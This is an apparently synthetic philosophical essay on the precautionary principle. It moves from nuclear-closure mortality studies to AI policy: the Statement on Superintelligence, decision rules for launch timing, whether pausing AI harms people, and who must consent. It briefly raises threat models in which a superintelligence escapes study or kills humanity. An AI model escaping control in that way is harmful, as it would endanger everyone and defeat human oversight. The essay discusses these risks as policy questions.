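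In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan's switch from nuclear power to imported fossil fuels after the Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. By comparing regions, they estimated how much higher prices reduced electricity use and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. Their estimate was about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, or about 4,600 nationally if the rate was the same elsewhere. The evacuation around Fukushima killed more than 1,200 people, and one projection puts the eventual deaths from radiation at about 130.

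The estimate has weaknesses. Imported fuel was expensive worldwide in those years, so the shutdown may not explain the whole price rise. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the government's energy-saving campaigns also raised mortality, mainly because people used less air conditioning on hot days, and the effects of the campaigns are hard to separate from those of the prices. On the other hand, the 1,280 deaths don't include any caused by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

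The comparison with the Fukushima accident is more misleading than any of these, because closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The right comparison is with the accidents the shutdown might have prevented, and Fukushima's toll is only a rough guide to how bad those would have been.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's reactor closures by training a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had filled most of the gap. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $12 billion a year in total. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the annual cost at €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from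 pollution deaths, and concluded that a government would have to considerably overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

A quick calculation supports them. The World Health Organization has projected about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. To save 1,100 lives a year, the closures would have had to prevent a disaster of that size every three or four years. Even at the toll of 60,000 that some critics of nuclear power give for Chernobyl, the closures would have had to prevent one such disaster every 55 years.

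The main objection to the German study concerns its baseline. Germany had decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power by about 2022, and the law that extended the reactors' lives was only a few months old when Fukushima happened. Measured against the 2002 plan, the 2011 decision only brought some closures forward, so fewer of the deaths count against it. Defenders of the phase-out also argue that it sped up investment in wind and solar power. If so, a forecast that keeps the reactors but leaves renewable energy unchanged exaggerates the harm. Both disputes are about the no-action forecast, and better evidence could narrow them.

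The versions of the principle do differently on this test. Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures, which the closures probably weren't. The strong form requires the owners of both reactors and coal plants to prove them safe, and the owners of coal plants would certainly fail. Applied evenly, it would close both and leave people without heat. It seemed to clearly support closing the reactors only because they were in the news. Under More's rule, the governments would have had to make the case for closing the reactors and count the deaths from coal. That would have been better here, but reactors are well understood and have decades of accident records, and the same rule may work badly for a new technology.

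Gardiner's second condition is not met, because people who lose their heating lose something they care about a great deal. Steel's consistency test rightly counts against closing reactors, as long as the harm is defined as death. If the harm is defined as a release of radiation, closing reactors passes the test easily, because the deaths from coal and cold no longer count.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

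The clearest strong-form precautionary rule proposed for AI is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it.

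The signatories disagree about how to describe the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions fit a strong-form precautionary rule, which bans an activity until its proponents have met the burden of proof. Whether such a rule seems like a ban depends on how soon one expects them to meet that burden.

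The word "safely" doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. In the running example, the risk of a launch falls below 1% after 29 years, but below one in a million only after 116. Many people now alive would see superintelligence under the looser standard, but almost none would under the stricter one. A consensus that a launch was safe would also form some time after it became safe, since researchers would have to produce the evidence and persuade one another. The public could refuse a system that every expert thought was safe, so the second requirement isn't about proof.

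Another difficulty is that the prohibition covers development as well as deployment. Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to come once researchers can study the actual system, and the Statement rules that out until they agree that building it is safe. If he is right, the prohibition blocks some of the evidence needed to lift it. But if a finished superintelligence could escape before anyone had studied it, the prohibition has to cover development to prevent that. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, which they might do by studying weaker systems.

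The organisers' poll is some evidence of public support. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone can dislike the status quo, or have no opinion on it, without opposing a race, so the 64% is the better figure to quote.

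The Statement also assumes that the danger arrives with superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which are abrupt catastrophes, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover. A rule that applies only above a certain level of ability does nothing about AI systems below it, even if there are many of them.

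### Whether extinction meets Gardiner's conditions

Extinction from AI fits three of Gardiner's four conditions fairly well. Estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, and there is no record of past launches to test them against. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and enough researchers take it seriously for it to count as realistic.

The condition about caring little for further gains is more doubtful. Several signatories of the Statement think it is met. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", because controllable AI tools could provide the benefits people want. But Bostrom forecasts a gain of 1,360 years of life for each person, and anyone who believed him would care about a gain that large. Whether Gardiner's rule applies therefore depends on a forecast of how much narrow AI can achieve in medicine without superintelligence.

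Maximin also favors caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case, and delay doesn't clearly have one. During the wait, an engineered pandemic or a rival's launch could kill everyone. That outcome is as bad as a failed launch, and by most estimates it is realistic enough to count. Launching and waiting then have the same worst case, so maximin favors neither. Martin Peterson formulated a stricter rule that excludes any option with some chance of an outcome worse than a fixed threshold. For AI, it would exclude every option, as Sunstein predicted.

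The natural response is that extinction is much more likely if we launch today (20% in the running example) than if we wait a year (about 0.1%, from other technologies). This is a good argument for waiting, but it relies on probabilities, and Gardiner's rule was meant for people who don't have any. Someone who trusts these figures enough to break the tie should use them for the whole decision, as Binder's model does.

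Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* proposes that when probabilities are unknown, one can still compare how bad each option's worst case is and how much would be lost by avoiding the worst of them. Sunstein accepts maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when one worst case is far worse than the other and the loss from avoiding it is modest. He warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health and safety, but concludes that strong protective measures can be reasonable when nobody can estimate the chance of a real catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also recalls, as a warning, that the philosopher Jon Elster once offered nuclear power as a good case for maximin.

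### Certain deaths and possible extinction

The 62 million deaths a year occur in every scenario in which AI development is delayed, including the best one. They are therefore a known harm rather than the worst case of delay, though advocates of speed sometimes present them as the worst case. Under maximin, known harms count only if they are part of the worst outcome.

Whether the losses from refusing a launch can be as bad as extinction depends on what makes extinction bad. If only the people now alive matter, a failed launch deprives each of them of about 40 years of life, and refusing a launch that would have worked deprives each of them of 1,360. Two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities then lead to opposite decisions.

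| Option | Years of life if a launch would succeed | Years of life if it would fail | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Someone who follows maximin never launches, while someone who follows minimax regret launches now. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best you could have done. Philosophers have proposed both rules as ways of making the precautionary principle exact, but Steel remarks that the principle can't be identical to both because they contradict each other.

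The answer changes if people also care whether humanity survives. Minimax regret favors never launching once they value humanity's survival more than 1,320 extra years of their own lives, as long as humanity would survive without superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the lives of future generations matter roughly as much as our own would value survival far more than that, and would consider extinction the much worse outcome.

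Some philosophers go further and hold that certain outcomes are so terrible that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh them. If extinction is one of them, the 62 million deaths can't outweigh it. This view is hard to maintain. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of the principle are difficult to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. The paper acknowledges that readers may respond by rejecting the proofs' conditions instead of the principle.

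Defenders can also reply that such proofs don't apply when probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared, which describes AI fairly well. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends some of Peterson's earlier proofs to those cases, which seems to weaken this reply. In practice, nobody treats extinction as infinitely bad. We don't shut every virus laboratory or ground every flight to slightly lower the chance of a fatal pandemic.

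### A consistent rule for a pause

The running example shows how Steel's version applies to AI. He advises choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. If the harm is "tens of millions of deaths", the principle rules out every plan, because a launch might cause them and a delay certainly will. So the harm has to be extinction. A limit on the probability of extinction can serve as the standard of evidence, and the same limit must apply to launching and waiting. The table assumes a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

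| Years of delay | Risk from the launch | Risk from other dangers during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 21 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

A 1% limit rules out every plan, because it forbids both launching before year 29 and waiting beyond year 10. The strictest limit that allows any plan is about 2.1%, with a launch after roughly 21 years. A 3% limit allows any delay between 18 and 30 years. The efficiency test then favours 18, because each further year means 62 million more deaths. The test therefore counts ordinary deaths, which the rule had set aside.

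On these figures, both a permanent ban and a launch today fail the consistency test. This result depends on the forecast. If the hazard were 1% a year, no plan would meet any limit below about 8%. The result also depends on assessing the risk over the whole delay. A government that renewed a ban one year at a time would see a risk of only 0.1% at each renewal, and could keep renewing it for centuries without any single renewal exceeding its limit.

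## Whether delaying AI harms those it might have saved

In a manifesto published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Fortune (2023) reported that he also called deaths that a prevented AI could have averted "a form of murder". A critical reply in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence now in effect want to, because the prohibition they call for would also delay any medicine that only a superintelligence could invent.

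A milder version of the charge appeared in 2026, in the comments under Bostrom's paper on LessWrong. An advocate of faster AI wrote that a pause would probably "cause grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A critic answered that slower progress is only a forgone benefit. The advocate replied that a person who dies of cancer because others stopped the cure from arriving in time is dead, whatever the delay is called. The critic conceded that death harms the person who dies, but blamed the disease rather than the people who slowed the research.

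The critic was mainly worried about the burden of proof. People demand a stronger justification for a policy that does harm than for one that fails to prevent it, so calling a pause harmful makes its supporters' task harder. The critic thought that even talk of a "cost" in lives treats faster AI as the default, and observed that Bostrom writes of costs instead of harms. (Bostrom does warn that badly run pauses "could do more harm than good", but he is thinking of ones that backfire.)

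The worry is justified for "harm" but not for "cost". Every option has a cost compared with some other option, so we can also count the lives a launch would cost compared with waiting. Changing the baseline for counting costs doesn't change which option is best, but applying a stricter rule to harms can.

### Two accounts of harm

On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. On the before-and-after account, an act harms someone if it makes them worse off than they were before.

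Suppose a government bans superintelligence for ten years, and a healthy woman of 70 dies of a stroke in the eighth year. Without the ban, a successful launch would have given her centuries more life. On the counterfactual account, the ban did her enormous harm. On the before-and-after account, it did her none, because she was as healthy the day after the ban as the day before, and the stroke caused her later decline.

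Both accounts face problem cases. In an example from Ben Bradley (2012), Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been if Batman had given him the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from Frances Howard-Snyder in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The prisoner is no worse off than he would have been without Franz, yet Franz plainly harmed him.

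The before-and-after account fails when the victim never had what they should have had. Thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs because their mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. The drug harmed them, even though they had no healthy limbs to lose. Similarly, a nurse who secretly replaces a patient's antibiotics with water harms him, even if he only stays as ill as he was.

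The golf clubs example supports the critic's position, and the nurse example supports the advocate's. Whether a pause is more like keeping a present or replacing a medicine depends on whether people have a claim to the cure, which neither account settles.

The counterfactual account does not clearly favour the advocate either, because a pause may also leave people better off than they would have been. In the running example, a one-year pause loses the roughly 50 million lives that an immediate launch would have saved, but it also lowers the launch risk from 20% to 18%, which prevents about 159 million expected deaths among everyone else. If a successful launch gives each survivor 1,400 years, the pause leaves worse off only those people whose chance of dying that year is above about 2.5%. In rich countries, people typically reach that level in their seventies.

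If the launch risk is 2% and also falls by a tenth each year, the result is the opposite, because the pause would prevent about 16 million expected deaths but add about 61 million. The advocate acknowledged that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die. Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* defends this view with two stories about a rescuer driving to save five people from the tide. In the first, the rescuer passes a man in some other danger and leaves him to die because stopping would mean losing the five. In the second, the man is trapped on the road, and the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over him. In both stories, one man dies and five live if the rescuer drives on, but driving on seems permissible only in the first.

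Foot explains the difference by asking how the driver is related to the sequence of events that kills the man. People do harm if they start such a sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence or if they remove something that would have stopped it. She thinks the difference matters because a right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than a right to be helped.

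On this account, the critic is right that cancer kills the patient, since supporters of a pause didn't cause the disease. Andreessen's word "murder" is also wrong because murder normally requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and people who want a pause are trying to prevent deaths, even if they are mistaken about how.

Some critics of the distinction between doing and allowing harm suspect that it merely reflects how people frame losses and gains, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The philosopher Frances Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote before a plague of snakes arrives, and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Killing that person still seems wrong. Kamm concludes that the right baseline for the distinction is usually what would happen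 if the agent didn't intervene.

"Not intervening" is hard to define for a government. A ban on AI development is clearly an intervention. Refusing to build power lines for a data centre looks more like withholding help, though it might delay AI by the same amount. This gives some support to the critic's suspicion of hidden defaults, because people who disagree about what the state owes AI companies will also disagree about which policy counts as not intervening.

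Whether the victim would have died anyway matters more in judging a failure to save than in judging a killing. Another work called *Killing and Letting Die* argues that killing is objectionable even if someone else would have killed the victim moments later. Failing to save a person is generally objectionable only if saving them would have benefited them. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a patient who dies during the delay loses nothing from it if the launch would have killed her. But developers can't excuse a fatal launch by pointing out that its victims would all have died within a century.

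### Stopping someone else's rescue

A pause imposed by law does more than withhold help, because it stops other people who are trying to help. Philosophers study this kind of interference with cases in which, for example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net and someone moves the net away. The person who moves it hasn't pushed the man, but has done more than stand by.

Jeff McMahan proposed that removing such a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it and it either isn't yet working or needs continued support. A firefighter who moves his own net away from a falling man to catch two other people therefore allows the man to die, while an enemy who takes the net away kills him. The enemy's malice might explain why the two cases seem different. The philosopher Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, removes the malice by having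 a bystander take the net to save his own wife. She thinks the bystander may take the net if it is his, but not if it belongs to the falling man.

A pause on AI prevents a rescue less directly, by stopping a net from being made. The table extends the main accounts to that case, assuming that a successful AI launch would have saved people.

| Account | A company abandons its own project | A government stops the company |
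|---|---|---|
| Foot, as usually read | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |
| Warren Quinn | Allowing harm | Doing harm |
| McMahan | Allowing harm | Doing harm |
| Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland | Allowing harm | Enabling harm, which is between the two |

Quinn classifies the government's ban as doing harm because the government's most direct contribution to the deaths is an action. Barry and Øverland hold that people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. All four accounts give a company more freedom to stop its own work than the advocate's language suggests, but they differ on governments.

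In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu criticise McMahan for letting his definition depend on moral judgements. To decide whether a doctor killed a patient by switching off a machine, McMahan has to ask whose machine it was. Persson and Savulescu suspect that he classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, the classification can't explain why they are permissible.

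Their objection is especially serious for AI. A company may own its chips and software, but supporters of a ban dispute that it has the right to build a machine that could kill everyone. Anyone who says that the ban harms patients because the company was entitled to proceed has assumed the right that is in dispute.

### The retired scientist and the two surgeons

The critic in the LessWrong exchange described a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure. On the counterfactual account, her retirement harms every patient the cure would have saved. Hardly anyone believes this, because patients have no right to her labour. Nor would most people say that an agency harms those patients by rejecting her grant application, unless it had a duty to fund her. But in both examples someone declines to help, whereas a legal pause also stops people who want to continue developing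 AI.

The advocate therefore imagined a gunman forcing a surgeon to stop an operation. The patient does seem to have a complaint against the gunman. Malice doesn't fully explain this, since a gunman who wanted the surgeon to treat the gunman's daughter instead would still wrong the patient. McMahan's rule gives the same result, because the surgeon, not the gunman, was providing the help. The example shows that blocking a rescue can be worse than declining to perform one.

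The critic replied that force can't make the difference, because a surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient, and nobody forced him. This is correct, but the surgeon has cut the patient open and accepted a duty to finish. He helped create the danger, and the patient is worse off than before. Stopping research on a cure that doesn't exist yet is different. Shutting down an AI that was already running patients' treatment would be more like walking out of the operation.

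The critic also suggested asking whether the victim could sue, but courts are a poor guide here because the law may follow the intuition in dispute. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, observe that American law held drug companies liable for deaths from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for deaths that followed from failing to make a vaccine. They cite this as an example of people judging acts more harshly than omissions with the same results.

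### A rescue that endangers bystanders

These examples all favour the rescuer too much, because none of the surgeons endangers anyone outside the operating theatre. Foot's example fits AI better. She asks whether we may save many lives by making a substance if the process would expose one person to deadly fumes. She thinks we may not, even though the death would be a side effect. If she is right, an official who closes the factory making the substance doesn't wrong the patients as the gunman does, because the factory had no right to save them in that way.

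Rescuers may still impose some risk on other people. Suppose a man is driving his dying wife to hospital at high speed past a school, and a police officer makes him slow down. Speeding would have raised his wife's chance of survival by ten percentage points, with a 2% chance of killing a child. On average, making him slow down causes more deaths than it prevents, but many people would defend the officer. We do let ambulances run red lights, though, so a rescue must justify some level of danger.

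Launching superintelligence differs from running Foot's factory because nearly everyone it endangers is also someone it might save. It is more like releasing a gas over a town where everybody has a fatal disease, knowing that it will either cure them all or kill them all. The complaint that the factory sacrifices one person for others is much weaker in this case, though the townspeople can still object that nobody asked for their consent.

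Charlotte Unruh argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act raises somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. In the running example, launching today raises almost everyone's risk of dying this year from an average of 0.8% to 20%, but on Bostrom's figures it also increases their life expectancy. For most people, then, the launch meets Unruh's condition if the harm is an early death, but not if it is a shorter life expectancy.

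### How people judge harm by omission

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested the preference for omissions in vaccination experiments published in 1990 (summarised in Baron and Ritov 1994). Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000. These subjects averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent whose limit was 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, which would raise the child's chance of death by 4 in 10,000.

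The reluctance fell sharply when the experimenters said that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. Baron and Ritov suggest that people otherwise treat vaccine deaths and flu deaths as separate kinds of loss, and give more weight to the deaths they would cause.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that such studies had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that this reluctance would be a bias. Asch, Baron and colleagues found some evidence from real choices in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. They sent surveys to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist vaccination, though readers of such a magazine may not be typical parents.

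Later work supports a moderate effect. In a 1991 experiment, subjects read about a tennis player who hopes his opponent will eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Ten of the 33 subjects thought it worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to say nothing while his opponent chose it, and none thought the opposite. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people in 2020 and again found that people judged the recommendation more harshly. Yeung, Yay and Feldman's 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples found an average difference between actions and omissions of 0.45 standard deviations. The difference was larger for moral judgements than for decisions, and there were some signs of publication bias.

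Baron and Ritov call the preference a bias because it stops people from achieving their own goals. This is convincing for a parent who only wants the child to live, since the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, but less so for Foot's driver, who would have to kill one person to save others. A launch is closer to the vaccine case, so an opponent who relies only on the difference between acts and omissions may be making the same mistake as parents who refuse the vaccine.

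The bias towards inaction could also favour a launch. Launching is an act for a developer, but for a legislator the act is imposing a pause, and letting the race continue is the omission. In experiments published in 1992, Ritov and Baron found that when keeping the status quo required action, subjects tended to do nothing and let it change. Legislators might similarly find it easier to accept a catastrophe they had failed to prevent than deaths they could trace to their own pause.

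### What each answer implies for a pause

If a pause counts as doing harm, its supporters must show more than that it would save slightly more lives than it would take. The one-year pause in the running example prevents about three expected deaths for each one it adds, and most people think it wrong to kill one person to save three. But most people also think it right to stop someone who is endangering others, even if that person is on the way to a rescue. A developer whose AI kills people has also done harm on every account in the table, so even if a pause does harm, its supporters don't bear the whole burden of proof.

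A pause is easier to justify if it only withholds a benefit, but its supporters still have to take into account the people who die. Foot herself writes that we often have a strict duty to prevent harm, and that refusing help can be a gross failure of charity. Governments have such duties to protect their citizens' health. A ban that barely improved the safety of an AI launch would be wrong even if disease, rather than the ban, caused all the deaths.

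Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting people die is as bad as killing them, and warns that our contrary intuitions may be prejudice or selfishness. Persson and Savulescu also reject the distinction. Even McMahan, quoted in the online notes *doing and allowing*, finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that would be lost.

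On this view, a death during a pause counts the same as a death from a failed launch. The one-year pause is then worthwhile if the launch risk is 20% and a mistake if it is 2%, so the advocate and the critic would have to agree on how dangerous the launch is.

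## Whose baseline counts and who must consent

People who agree on how dangerous a launch would be may still want different dates for it, because they have different amounts to lose. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years is an average over a wide range. According to American life tables, a 10-year-old can expect about 69 more years and an 80-year-old about nine.

### What an 80-year-old and a 10-year-old could accept

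The table applies Bostrom's formula for choosing between launching now and never launching to three people, first using his figure of 1,400 years and then assuming that superintelligence adds only 20 years to each life.

| Person | Years left without a launch | Tolerable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Tolerable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 9 | 99.4% | 69% |
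| Average person | 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 10-year-old | 69 | 95.1% | 22% |

All three would accept almost any risk for 1,400 years of life, but only because their alternative is never to launch. They disagree much more when they can wait. An 80-year-old man has about a 5.5% chance of dying within a year. If the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, he should want to launch immediately at any risk below about a third, including the 20% in the running example.

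A 10-year-old girl has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of dying within a year, which is lower than the death rate Bostrom expects after a launch. If she thinks only of herself, she should want to wait about 26 years, until the launch risk is a little over 1%. That wait would raise her life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,370. It would cut the 80-year-old man's from 1,120 years to little more than nine, since hardly anyone his age lives to 106.

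Wealth matters too. Bostrom points out that people whose lives are hard can rationally accept a higher risk for a chance at a much better life. Suppose a launch would give two people the same quality of life and 60 more years to live instead of 40. The one whose current life is 80% as good should accept a risk of up to 47%, and the one whose current life is only 20% as good should accept up to 87%.

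Bostrom argues that the shorter lifespans of people in poor countries outweigh their lower average age, which would otherwise be a reason for them to prefer a later date. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much smaller, but doesn't disappear, when measured by the average number of years that people of all ages have left.

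This assumes the benefits reach everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. If a cure for ageing reached poor countries as slowly as AZT did, poor people would face the same risk as everyone else for a later or smaller gain.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than adding up everyone's interests would. People who are poor, ill or old have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are ill or old may not live until a launch becomes safer.

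Whether old people really are worse off than young ones depends on how one counts their years. Bostrom considers four ways.

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the ill | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people, according to Bostrom | Earlier |
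| Dying before about 70 | The young | Considerably later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years someone has already lived. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of therapy would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because the child has lived fewer years so far. Counting total years gives them equal claims, which seems right.

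But the case that counting total years favours an earlier launch is weaker than Bostrom suggests. On current life tables, an 80-year-old can expect to reach 89 and a 10-year-old only 79, because some children will die before they grow old. The child then has the shorter expected life and deserves the extra weight. Bostrom reaches the opposite result by assuming that decades of medical progress will lengthen the child's life. That progress would have to add more than ten years, and American life expectancy rose by only about ten years between 1950 and 2019. It might, but faster medical progress would also make waiting less deadly, which is a reason to launch later.

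On the "full cup" view, in the last row, the risk the child could accept for a longer life falls from 95% to about 2%. She can already expect to live about 57 or 58 of the 60 years that count, so a successful launch would add little more than one. The 80-year-old has already lived all 60, so he has little to lose.

Bostrom rejects the view that later years are worth less because he thinks they could be just as valuable in good health. In the study he cites of very old hospital patients, the people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. These findings are a good reason not to let young people decide how much old age is worth.

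Someone can agree that life at 90 could be as good as life at 30 and still object on grounds of fairness. The "fair innings" view in bioethics holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan before anyone gets more. Bostrom notes that this fair share would presumably grow if people normally lived to 500. But until a launch succeeds, a normal lifespan is about 80 years, and it may be unfair to risk a child's chance of reaching 80 to give a pensioner a chance of reaching 1,000.

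### People who do not exist yet

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted future people as well, and reached a very different conclusion about haste. He estimated that humanity could eventually settle enough of the universe to support more than 10²³ human lives. Each year of delay loses less than a billionth of that potential, because the stars will last for billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

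That figure is what a percentage point is worth, not how long anyone should wait. In the running example, someone who valued a billion-year future and faced no other dangers would launch after about 160 years, at a risk of roughly one in 100 million. If other technologies add a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, the best delay falls to about 29 years, as in Binder's model. Counting future people therefore lengthens the best delay from months to decades, but not to millions of years.

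Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent because he counts different people in each. But the change angers Häggström, who complains in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying it merely follows from the person-affecting view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for which analysis he published first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the other.

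Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, that the 2003 reasoning works for an asteroid that would leave no intelligent life on Earth, but not for AI. An AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, and might build a civilisation and settle the galaxy itself. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but would not necessarily mean the loss of 10²³ future lives.

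He concludes that we should weigh the deaths a launch might cause against those that delay would allow. He would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one. The arithmetic supports both judgements. A ten-point reduction would prevent 800 million expected deaths, compared with 62 million ordinary deaths during a one-year delay. A one-point reduction would prevent 80 million, compared with about 620 million ordinary deaths during a ten-year delay.

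By the same arithmetic, delay in the running example would remain worthwhile for about ten years. Barnett nevertheless favours acceleration, because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. As he observes, aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics did become safer through widespread use rather than long pauses, but humanity survived their early failures and could learn from them.

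In an earlier essay on the same forum, Barnett argued that the usual case for delay isn't strictly utilitarian. A utilitarian cares about how much wellbeing there is, whichever species has it. In his view, someone who assumes that human extinction would destroy nearly all future value, without showing that AIs would have less valuable lives, is favouring humans. He grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming that AIs would lack consciousness or cause great suffering, but he thinks few people have made that case in detail.

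One commenter replied that Barnett was shifting the burden of proof, because it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that it might turn out better or worse, and that we should suspend judgement. This defence is fragile, because if we expected the AI civilisation to be worth even one part in a million less than ours, a one-point reduction in risk would still be worth a delay of about ten years. The replacement argument succeeds only if we expect the two to be almost exactly equal in value, or refuse to make any estimate.

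Barnett's stronger objection is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty. He adds that a delay might only postpone an inevitable transition to a world run by AI. These are good reasons not to base a policy on 10²³ lives. But people who care about the next few generations don't need such long forecasts. One of Bostrom's readers calculated that even a modest concern for those generations lengthens the best delay from months to about a decade.

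### Who would have to agree to a launch

Bostrom and Barnett mainly ask which launch date would be best, and say much less about who may choose it. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. Häggström sees a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but still considered further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead without asking anyone else.

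Häggström argues for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't require every person's consent, because giving each of eight billion people a veto would in effect ban launching superintelligence and most other large projects. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than everyone's consent shouldn't be called informed consent, because some people would have no way to opt out. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks even a successful launch would need it, because superintelligence would transform every part of society.

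He also criticises Bostrom for saying "not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a shockingly elitist attitude. Bostrom could reply that his paper is about what would be good for people and recommends no policy. A doctor may likewise conclude that an operation is in a patient's interest before asking whether she wants it, but the doctor must still ask. The abstract of Bostrom's paper calls high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting", and it matters who accepts them.

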